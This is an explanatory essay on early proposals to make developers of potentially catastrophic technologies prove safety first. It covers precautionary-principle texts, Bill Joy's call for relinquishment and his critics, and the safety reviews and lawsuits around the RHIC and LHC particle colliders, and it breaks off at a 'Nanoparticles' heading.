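# Early calls to shift the burden of proof onto developers of catastrophic technologies

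## What does it mean to put the burden of proof on a developer?

Before 2015, some scientists, campaigners and writers argued that certain new technologies could do so much damage that nobody should build them until their makers had shown them to be safe. They mainly meant genetic engineering, nanotechnology (making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules) and artificial intelligence or robotics, which they grouped together as emerging technologies. They were concerned about global catastrophic risk, the risk of serious damage to human well-being worldwide, and especially about its worst form, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe damage to humanity's future. In one of the two best-known texts, published in *Wired* in 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy called for relinquishment, a decision not to develop the most dangerous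 technologies at all. In the other, from 2013, Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty, and environmental agreements already contained several wordings he could choose from.

These proposals borrow the idea of a burden of proof from the courtroom. Whoever bears the burden must produce the evidence, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. For most activities the objector bears it, so a firm may go on selling a product until someone shows that it does harm. According to *The precautionary principle*, an official EUR-Lex summary, consumers and their associations in the European Union must in most cases show that a product on the market is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are the exceptions.

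A company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes how this reversed burden of proof works. Lawmakers treat such substances as hazardous until someone proves otherwise, and the business that wants to sell them has to do the scientific work.

Any rule about the burden of proof has to specify five things: what triggers it, who must show what, to which standard, who judges, and what happens in the meantime. For medicines, the rule applies to every product in a listed class, even if nobody suspects that particular drug of being harmful. The company must supply the evidence on risk. The standard is what the Commission calls "sufficient certainty", which is less than complete certainty. A public authority judges the evidence, and until it decides, the drug stays off the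 market, except for tests.

### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to release an engineered microbe that would digest the plastic in the oceans. Scientists agree that the chance of the microbe killing everyone is between zero and 1 in 1,000, but they cannot narrow the range. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is between zero and 8 million. The regulator considers any chance above 1 in a million too high.

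The evidence is compatible with a chance of zero and with a chance of 1 in 1,000, so nobody can show whether the true chance is above or below 1 in a million. The release therefore goes ahead under the usual rule, which requires objectors to show that the chance is above 1 in a million, but stops under the reversed rule, which requires the company to show that it is below.

If further research shows that the chance is at most 1 in 10 million, both rules allow the release. If it shows that the chance is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, both rules forbid it. The burden of proof determines the outcome only while the evidence is inconclusive, which may be a long time for a new technology.

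The standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden, matters just as much. The company's original evidence would have been enough if the regulator had set the limit at 1 in 100, but no evidence of this kind could have met a limit of zero.

### Four wordings

Lawyers discuss reversed burdens of proof under the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective measures before scientists have established the harm. The rules differ a good deal, and some do not address the burden of proof.

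Paragraph 11 of the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) shifts the burden of proof onto proponents of activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature. They must show that the expected benefits are greater than the harm nature might suffer, and an activity should not go ahead while its possible adverse effects "are not fully understood". An activity with large, well-understood damage could pass the first test if its benefits were larger still. Hardly any new technology could pass the second when it is first invented. Activities likely to cause irreversible damage are to be avoided. The Charter does not specify who decides whether an activity meets these conditions.

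Ten years later, governments agreed to a much weaker rule, Principle 15 of the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Under this principle, a government facing the plastic-eating microbe could no longer defend inaction by pointing out that the danger was unproven. But the principle doesn't require the company to prove anything or the government to stop the release.

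The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmental activists in Racine, Wisconsin, goes furthest. It applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if the harm isn't serious, and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The participants wanted decisions to be made through an open and democratic process that includes the people affected. They set no standard of proof, so how strict the rule is remains almost entirely open.

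The European Commission took a middle position two years later. It required "reasonable grounds for concern" based on a preliminary scientific evaluation, so somebody had to make an initial case before any duty fell on the producer. The Commission would then reverse the burden only case by case, and it expressly refused to make reversal a general rule beyond the classes of product that already need approval. It was more specific than the others about the remaining parts. It said that deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political responsibility, that measures should be proportionate and not aim at zero risk, and that they should stay in force, while research continues, as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high.

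The World Charter and Wingspread shift the burden of proof, while Rio only stops uncertainty from serving as an excuse for inaction. The Commission's text rules out that excuse in general but shifts the burden only in some cases. The weaker reading has become the more common one among specialists, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that most experts agree the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden. Anyone who wants developers to prove safety therefore needs an argument for that specific rule, beyond an appeal to precaution.

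### When the first error is the last

Societies usually learn about dangers after harm has occurred. A regulator withdraws a medicine that has hurt some patients, a court makes the manufacturer pay, and the next manufacturer takes more care. The argument for a different approach to technologies that threaten everyone is that none of these responses would be possible after human extinction. The philosopher Rupert Read, in the University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, therefore states the precautionary principle as a rule that those who advocate an action that could cause widespread harm must show that the harm will not occur.

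A clean record is also poor evidence of safety. If each release of the invented microbe carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, a hundred releases would still pass without disaster about 90 per cent of the time. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued more generally in 2014 that models of complex systems contain only the part of reality that scientists can get at, so a model that predicts no harm does not justify exposing a whole system to something poorly understood. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes the passage in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024).

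This is a strong argument for demanding evidence in advance, but it applies only to harms that are both worldwide and irreversible. Most of the chemicals and building projects discussed in the environmental texts don't threaten harm of that kind. The argument also doesn't establish which threshold between zero and 1 in 100 a regulator should use.

### Three objections

Putting the burden of proof on a developer need not mean requiring proof that a technology will never do harm. Nobody can prove that about a new thing, and a rule that demanded it would forbid everything. Drug companies bear the burden and still bring medicines to market, because they can run trials in which any harm falls on a limited number of people. Nobody can run a small trial of a disaster that would be worldwide if it happened at all. The developer of a catastrophic technology therefore has mostly theory and models to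 offer, which is the evidence that Taleb and colleagues distrust. A reversed burden in such a field works as a ban unless the rule's author can say what evidence would be enough.

Delay also causes deaths. If a treatment would save 10,000 people a year, two years of extra testing would lead to 20,000 deaths that it could have prevented. Sunstein notes that measures that removed every worst case from artificial intelligence would also remove very large gains in health, safety and wealth. But governments have also reacted too slowly to real dangers, and *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) cites a collection of such cases, including asbestos. A regulator can weigh these two kinds of error against each other for ordinary products, but they are less alike when a disaster would be final, because a postponed benefit usually still arrives and a lost future does not. This argument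 is weaker when the postponed technology would itself protect against catastrophe, as a vaccine might against a pandemic.

Sunstein's own, deeper objection is that the precautionary principle in its strong form gives no guidance, rather than bad guidance, because every option, including regulation and inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. A principle that forbids whatever might do harm therefore forbids every option. In the microbe example, a ban would leave the plastic in the sea, where it may also do harm, so whoever proposed the ban would have to prove that the ban was safe.

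Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle helpful because they see only some of the risks, which makes it appear to favour one side. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on gains, assume that nature is benign, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind while neglecting how probable those dangers are. They also overlook the side effects of regulation.

The objection is strong against the Wingspread statement, which covers any threat of harm, although the participants also asked that all the alternatives be examined, including doing nothing. It barely applies to the Rio Declaration, which is limited to serious threats and cost-effective measures, or to the Commission, which wanted regulators to compare the costs of acting and of not acting. It is also much weaker when only one of the options could cause a global catastrophe, because the risks are then no longer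 similar in size.

### A narrower principle

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argued that it is sensible to guard against the worst case whenever an activity could end in catastrophe. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, which is its size multiplied by its probability. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but whose benefits lie far in the future. And sometimes no probability can be assigned, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

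Under Knightian uncertainty, a natural policy is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it with a choice between option A, which leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take B. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limited the rule to cases where the chooser lacks reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains given up, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the rejected option. He added that the threat must be realistic.

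The second condition is the main problem. As Sunstein concedes, it seldom holds for a disputed technology, since people dispute technologies precisely because they care about the gains. If giving up the gains would also expose people to catastrophe, maximin gives no clear answer. Requiring the threat to be realistic is a problem too, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic requires judging its probability.

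When the probability is known to lie within a range, as in the microbe example, Sunstein suggests asking whether one option is better across the whole range. A microbe that would save 10 million lives passes this test, since the expected loss is at most 8 million. For a microbe that would save a million, the test is inconclusive. The loss figure counts only people now alive. Including the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the possible loss far larger, and few benefits would then exceed it. Sunstein has no general solution, and describes the end of his 2024 article as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists. His principle identifies the cases that call for precaution, but a burden-of-proof rule must also settle who has to produce the evidence and how much would allow the work to resume.

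### The opposite rule

In 2004 the philosopher Max More argued for the opposite burden in *The Proactionary Principle*, which grew out of a summit held by the Extropy Institute, an organisation that championed technological progress and longer lives. He wrote that people's freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity and that "the burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". In his view, regulators should consider restrictions only where the possible impact has "both significant probability and severity". Even then they should discount the harm if people could adapt to it, and keep the restriction in proportion. They should also deal with known threats before hypothetical ones and count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy. A 2005 revision with the same title kept the sentence on the burden of proof and added a duty to revisit decisions.

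More was answering a real weakness in the strong precautionary wordings, which give no weight to what a society loses by refusing a technology. More (2006) complained that precaution treats a new idea as "guilty until proven innocent", and he counted Joy's relinquishment as an example. But his rule also goes beyond the usual one by requiring objectors to show that a harm is significantly probable as well as severe. They could not show this for the invented microbe, so the release would go ahead.

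More's method for handling mistakes is compensation, repair and "learning by acting", which only work if people survive the mistake. He did say that regulators choosing between restrictions should give irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, but he also gave more certain threats priority over less certain ones. These rules conflict when a technology has a small, unknown chance of killing everyone, because the harm is both irreversible and uncertain. For such conflicts he recommended the measure with the highest expected value, which nobody can calculate without knowing that chance.

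## What did Bill Joy ask for in 2000, and how well did his critics answer him?

Bill Joy worried about this kind of harm, irreversible and uncertain, though he did not think the chance of it was small. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, dated his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines. *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), the text of a talk he gave in October 1999, contains an early version of his argument but ends with a call for discussion. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (April 2000), he went further and called for relinquishment.

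### Joy's argument

Joy worried mainly about self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but an engineered virus, robot or molecular machine that can copy itself may keep spreading after its maker has lost control. If a device and all its copies each made one copy an hour, there would be more than 16 million of them after a day, given enough material and energy. Joy took his extreme case from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust within days, an accident nanotechnologists call grey goo.

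Joy then compared the new fields with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes scarce uranium or plutonium and know-how that governments keep secret. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither rare materials nor large plants, so a small group could do enormous harm with knowledge alone. Governments had developed the older weapons mostly in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He thought each advance would seem sensible by itself while the danger built up. In the same year Joy told Casey Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that he worried less about a megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome nobody had foreseen.

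Joy considered two other ways to escape the danger. The first was to settle other planets, but most people would stay behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. The second was to build shields. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late and have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that relinquishment was "the only realistic alternative", and he included in it limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

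Joy's rejection of shields is the weakest step in his argument. Drexler's shield might well be dangerous, but a diagnostic test or a network for spotting outbreaks would not be, and Joy gave no evidence that such defences would do as much harm as an engineered plague. He later partly changed his mind. By the time of his 2006 talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he was a venture capitalist whose firm had just raised $200 million for defence against pandemics and biological attacks. He still thought attackers had the advantage, because a defender has to stop every virus.

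### The precedent and its enforcement

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. In his account, the government realised that such weapons were very hard to create but, once created, would be easy to copy, so developing them would end up arming terrorists and hostile states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the renunciation to other countries.

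This precedent is less encouraging about enforcement. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which had no inspection system that might have caught violations, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police because the same research has uses in both commerce and weapons. He proposed verification on "an unprecedented scale", in computer networks as well as laboratories, and accepted that people would lose some privacy and companies some secrecy. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary, even if they suffered greatly for it.

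Joy's proposals don't amount to a burden-of-proof rule, because he wanted limits on knowledge and described no evidence of safety that would free a developer from them. He also didn't say who would decide whether a technology was too dangerous, or by what test. By his account, physicists preparing the first nuclear test in 1945 had calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and gone ahead, but he didn't say what chance would have been low enough. He later said in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss 2003) that the essay would have been less striking if he had proposed solutions. In an address reported by the Foresight Institute, he also denied wanting to ban any type of research and said he was only calling for common sense. This is hard to reconcile with what he had written about limiting the pursuit of knowledge.

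### Convincing an actuary

Joy came closer to a burden-of-proof rule when he proposed compulsory insurance. He told Reiss that investors kept putting money into risky fields "because they don't have to pay the bill". In June 2004 Jon Gertner reported in the *New York Times Magazine* that Joy wanted businesses to insure against catastrophes if their peers considered their research risky. *Bill Joy in NYT* (JohnHeron) quotes the passage and Joy's suggestion that guilds of scientists could restrict access to dangerous information. In the 2006 talk Joy applied the idea to medicines. A company would no longer need a regulator's approval, but "you'd have to convince an actuary that it would be safe". In June 2006 he told *New Scientist* that dangerous products would become expensive and that companies would withdraw the most expensive ones (Huang 2006, *How much do we need to know?*).

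Such a law would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to find an insurer before going ahead and supply the evidence. If the evidence were inconclusive, the insurer would charge more or refuse. If the insurer of the plastic-eating microbe owed $1 million for every death, killing all 8 billion people would cost it $8,000 trillion. At an assumed 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, a fair premium would be $8 trillion, which no company could pay. If further research showed that the chance was at most 1 in 10 million, the premium would fall to $800 million or less, which a very valuable product might cover. The company would therefore have a good reason to pay for the research.

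But nobody could pay out $8,000 trillion, roughly 70 times the world's annual economic output. Joy had raised a version of this problem in note 11 of the essay, where he quoted David Forrest on strict liability, a legal rule that makes developers pay for any harm they cause, even if they weren't careless. Forrest reasoned that no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so under this rule nobody should ever develop nanotechnology. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he found "not a comforting thought".

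Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because it spreads a loss over many customers, and this loss would strike all of them and the insurer at once. An insurer with $10 billion in capital can lose no more than that, so it could cover a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction for a premium of $10 million, and no one would survive to file a claim. If the law required insurers to hold enough capital to cover the whole loss, none could offer a policy, and the rule would work as a ban. Compulsory insurance makes more sense for accidents that society would survive, such as the escape of a germ that killed thousands of people. For the worst cases, somebody other than an insurer would have to judge the evidence.

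### Driving research underground

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's concerns and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he disagreed about the remedy. He argued that nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller components in all of technology and that countless separate projects contribute to it, so there is no central effort to stop. He thought banning such a broad field would drive the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise.

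Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which developers give up particular dangerous designs and keep the rest of the field. They would not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. They could also adopt a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a machine has to obtain the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. As evidence that defences can keep up, Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses, whose damage he put at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks.

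Joy could answer that a ban might slow dangerous research a great deal without ending it, because underground laboratories have trouble recruiting experts and buying equipment. Terrorists would also ignore Kurzweil's own rule against machines that replicate in the wild. The comparison with computer viruses is not very reassuring, because people who defend computers can learn from attacks that succeed. Kurzweil conceded that biological viruses are deadlier, but expected society to respond to them much more intensely.

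Joy and Kurzweil agreed more than this exchange suggests. Kurzweil wrote that any disagreement between them was about the "granularity" of relinquishment, and Joy had written of limiting "certain" technologies, without saying which. Joy recalled in 2006 that they had recently written an article together in the *New York Times* about the danger of publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

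### The cost in cures

Max More, who later wrote the Proactionary Principle, replied in May 2000 in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He called relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to everyone else. He believed fine-grained limits could reduce the danger of accidents, but only among developers willing to accept them. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, along with defences against them.

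Nuclear weapons are a better example for Joy than More allowed. Only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them, so imperfect controls have probably made the world safer. But the example supports Joy only partly, because the world has survived with nine nuclear powers and might not survive the escape of even one replicator.

More also called relinquishment unethical, because billions of people would keep suffering from diseases that the technologies might cure. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. He wrote that Joy had biased the comparison by judging that relinquishment would require little sacrifice and was likely to work.

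Joy could reply that extinction would also end the search for cures. The strength of this reply depends on how long the technologies are on hold. Suppose that 10 million more people die each year without them. A ten-year moratorium would then lead to 100 million deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, it would save more lives than that if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. A century of relinquishment would lead to a billion deaths and would have to lower the chance by more than 12.5 points. Counting future generations would make either much easier to justify. But someone who is unsure how large the danger is has far more reason to accept a halt that ends when the evidence improves, and Joy described no way for relinquishment to end.

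More added that survival alone was not enough for him. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds, he would not necessarily choose it over the free search for knowledge and progress. No evidence about risk could settle that disagreement, although extinction would also end progress.

### Society as a brake

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, complained that Joy treated technology as if nothing else affected its course. They recalled the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon power homes and cars. In the late 1990s genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable too, until protesters, regulators and consumers intervened. Aventis earned less than $1 million licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions when StarLink turned up in other crops.

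Brown and Duguid also doubted that anything could replicate without limit. A replicator depends on its environment, and the artificial ones of the time worked only in carefully controlled conditions. People can change an environment to stop something from spreading, as they have with sanitation and health codes. They warned that exaggerating a threat does harm too. Thomas Malthus's reasoning implied that the population would grow 256-fold by 2000, when it actually grew about sixfold, and his argument helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

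Some of their reassurances have aged badly. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or learning abilities of a five-year-old, and AI models now converse fluently. Their point about environments is sound for delicate machines but much weaker for germs, because the human body would be a suitable environment for an engineered pathogen. And society curbed StarLink only after it had contaminated other crops, which would be too late to prevent the accidents Joy feared.

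Brown and Duguid, however, wanted society to act before disaster struck, and they called for radically new institutions. Joy also said, in the interview with Walker, that society would have to develop new mechanisms. Brown and Duguid were right that he relied too heavily on the consciences of individual scientists. They also acknowledged that warnings like his help bring about the response that keeps the warnings from coming true.

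### Alternatives to relinquishment

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, drew up guidelines after a workshop in 1999. Nanotechnologists were not to build artificial replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. This restriction was far narrower than the moratorium on nanotechnology that the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, soon demanded. The guidelines were voluntary and relied on self-regulation, so developers would mostly have checked their own work. Brown and Duguid note that the institute followed the example of the US National Institutes of Health, which had issued rules for genetic engineering. But that agency can withhold money from laboratories that break its rules, a power the Foresight Institute lacked.

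In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed with Joy's critics that people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He also agreed with Joy that one breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. He proposed differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. A government might, for example, fund broad vaccines before research into making viruses more infectious. Developing protective technologies first can reduce the risk even if the dangerous ones eventually arrive too. But somebody has to distinguish protective from dangerous research in advance, and the same experiment may be both. Bostrom's proposal doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof when the distinction is unclear.

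The environmental writer Bill McKibben defended giving up some technologies for a different reason. In *Enough* (2003) he opposed genetically redesigning children and other radical enhancements of human beings, mainly because he thought they would take the meaning out of people's lives. A runner whose parents had chosen her genes for endurance, for example, could not be sure that a victory was her own. McKibben would have objected even if the technology were perfectly safe, so a developer could not satisfy him by proving it safe. His case does not depend on Joy's forecasts, but it will persuade only people who share his view of a good life.

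### A global ban or a narrower rule

Kurzweil and More had the stronger argument against a worldwide ban on whole fields of research. Enforcing one would have required inspectors in biology laboratories and electronics firms worldwide, with the consent of every major government, and it would have stopped a great many treatments to stop a few weapons. Joy's own precedent also counts against such a ban, since the countries that gave up biological weapons continued other biological research.

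Their objections are much weaker against a narrower rule that nobody may build anything able to spread by itself outside a laboratory until an independent authority has accepted evidence that it is safe. Most medicine, nanotechnology and robotics could continue as before, so far fewer cures would be lost, though some vaccines contain live viruses that copy themselves. Researchers would also have less reason to work in secret if they could apply for approval. Brown and Duguid's argument supports such a rule, because the authority would be one of the new institutions they called for.

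More's point about less cautious developers still applies, since they would ignore a narrow rule as readily as a broad one. The rule could prevent what Joy said he feared most, accidents at law-abiding companies, but society would need defences against everyone else. None of the critics addressed the harder problem of what evidence the authority could accept in place of a trial in the wild.

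## What happened when people demanded proof of safety first?

Physicists had already faced this problem in 1999, because the only direct test of a new particle collider is to switch it on. A few years later, campaigners demanded a halt to new nanomaterials but didn't get one. In 2014, a group of scientists won the halt they demanded to experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

### Physicists review their own machines

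The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. In 1999, after *Scientific American* described the machine, a reader named Walter Wagner asked whether it might create a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek ruled that out but mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two lighter kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might pull in nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but the *Sunday Times* still asked whether RHIC would be the final experiment, as Kapusta (2008) recounts in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*.

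Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, Jaffe and Busza, to examine the disaster scenarios. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued that a catastrophe would require four unlikely conditions at once. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last, the collisions would have to produce such lumps, and the lumps would have to be negatively charged. The review also argued that cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon without converting it into strange matter. The physicists saw no reason for delay, and RHIC started in 2000.

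CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, handled its far more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in the same way. Its management commissioned a safety report, published in 2003, and an update in 2008. Four of the update's five authors worked at CERN and the fifth in Moscow. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on Earth equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes.

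That comparison is incomplete because whatever a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at high speed, perhaps straight through the planet, while some of a collider's products could be slow enough to stay. For black holes, Ellis and colleagues resolved this problem by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would have been destroyed long ago. The group found no basis for concern.

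This is good evidence because it rests on observation as well as theory, but physicists needed several attempts to reach it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), their assurances about black holes in 1999 turned out to be substantially mistaken. CERN's 2003 group relied on the prediction that any black hole would evaporate at once, and the 2008 assessment added further arguments for safety. Scientists normally replace weak arguments with better ones, but a laboratory that starts its machine on the basis of the first argument risks relying on a weak one.

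The reviewers were also close to the work. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at Brookhaven could have helped its competitor CERN. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner doubted that Brookhaven's panel was impartial. He cited a proposal by the physicist Francesco Calogero for two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and one to try to prove the experiments dangerous. Kapusta replied that physicists enjoy attacking each other's calculations anyway. Outside physicists did find a loophole in the argument from the Moon, since a strangelet created there might break up before it could grow.

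### When the safety argument is wrong

A review that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion is giving the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote out what is missing:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster if it is. The first product is still about 1 in a billion. The second is 1/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the review's figure. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000.

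A 1 in 500 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They also examine a calculation by Arnon Dar and two other physicists, who put the strangelet risk at RHIC below 1 in 500 million a year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake.

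In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument based on the Earth's survival. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion a year, but nobody knew that when the machine started.

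The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues imagined a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, which they thought too bold to assume without a substantive argument. Physicists had a partial answer, which was that a mistake in a proof of safety does not make the machine dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues observed that the assumptions needed to undermine the cosmic-ray evidence would not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. A figure well below 0.15 per cent therefore seems reasonable, but it is a judgement, and the safety reviews did not try to defend any such figure.

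Independent arguments can greatly reduce the estimated risk. If a second argument in the invented example also has a 1 in 500 chance of being flawed, and shares no assumptions with the first, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 250,000. The total risk then falls to about 3 in a billion, or 24 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues praised the analysis of black holes behind CERN's 2008 review for being layered in this way. An authority that cannot ask for a trial could instead ask for several independent arguments, checked by people with no stake in the result.

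### How small a risk is small enough?

Jaffe and colleagues explicitly declined to say what chance of disaster would be acceptable, so Brookhaven's review had no stated standard of proof. The physicist Adrian Kent showed why this mattered in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). Dar's group had tried to reassure people by putting the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million over the life of an experiment. With 6 billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 120 expected deaths. The true risk could be far smaller, but an upper limit doesn't show that it is.

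In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner proposed weighing costs against benefits, which makes the size of the risk matter more than who has to prove it. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) sets out Posner's figures for the RHIC collider. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling that to allow for future lives, and valuing each life at $50,000. He put the chance of the collider causing this loss at 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 3 per cent a year, this risk costs about $500 million. He assumed the collider's research was worth $250 million a year, which left a net benefit of $400 million after the machine's costs. Including the risk turned this into a net loss of $100 million.

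Parson objects that small changes in these uncertain numbers reverse the answer. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 500 million a year, the risk costs only $10 million and the collider is worth running. But Posner had also cut the value of a life a hundredfold for very unlikely disasters, for reasons Parson finds unpersuasive. More usual values would raise the loss 40 to 100 times. Even the smaller risk would then cost between $400 million and $1 billion, and the collider would again not be worth running. A cost-benefit calculation therefore still needs a rule, such as a burden of proof, for choosing the probability when experts disagree.

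Posner also wanted a federal board to conduct mandatory reviews of research in fields such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics. The board would forbid any project it found to create an undue risk to human survival. If the evidence were inconclusive, the board could not make that finding and the project would go ahead.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees, who helped devise the cosmic-ray argument in 1983, asked in *Our Final Hour* (2003) who is entitled to accept such a risk for everyone else. Volunteers in a drug trial consent to the danger, but nobody had asked the rest of the world about RHIC. Lowering the probability or increasing the benefit does not fully answer that objection. The book is better known for its estimate that civilisation has no better than even odds of surviving the century. In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through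 International Law*, Wilson restates this as a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim.

### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC, naming CERN and several American agencies as defendants. They relied on a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" beforehand. A victory would have forced the agencies to write a study but would not have required them to prove that the collider was safe.

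The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), who wanted proof that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, lost before any judge had considered the physics. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The court also ruled that the European precautionary documents the plaintiffs cited had no force in American law, and that the debate over the collider's safety belonged in the political process. It expressly left open whether the plaintiffs had standing to sue.

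Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided that he had no standing. A plaintiff must show a credible threat of harm, and "speculative fear of future harm" is not enough. The judges added that even if Wagner had shown a credible threat, the American government did not control CERN and could not have stopped the LHC. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also rejected a complaint about the LHC in 2010, because the complainant had not explained coherently how the collider would cause damage.

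Objectors therefore bore the ordinary burden of proof before a court would hear their case. They had to show a credible danger before anyone had to show safety, and a disaster that has never happened nearly always looks speculative. The judges had reason to require this, since otherwise anyone who could describe a catastrophe could halt an experiment.

### Nanoparticles

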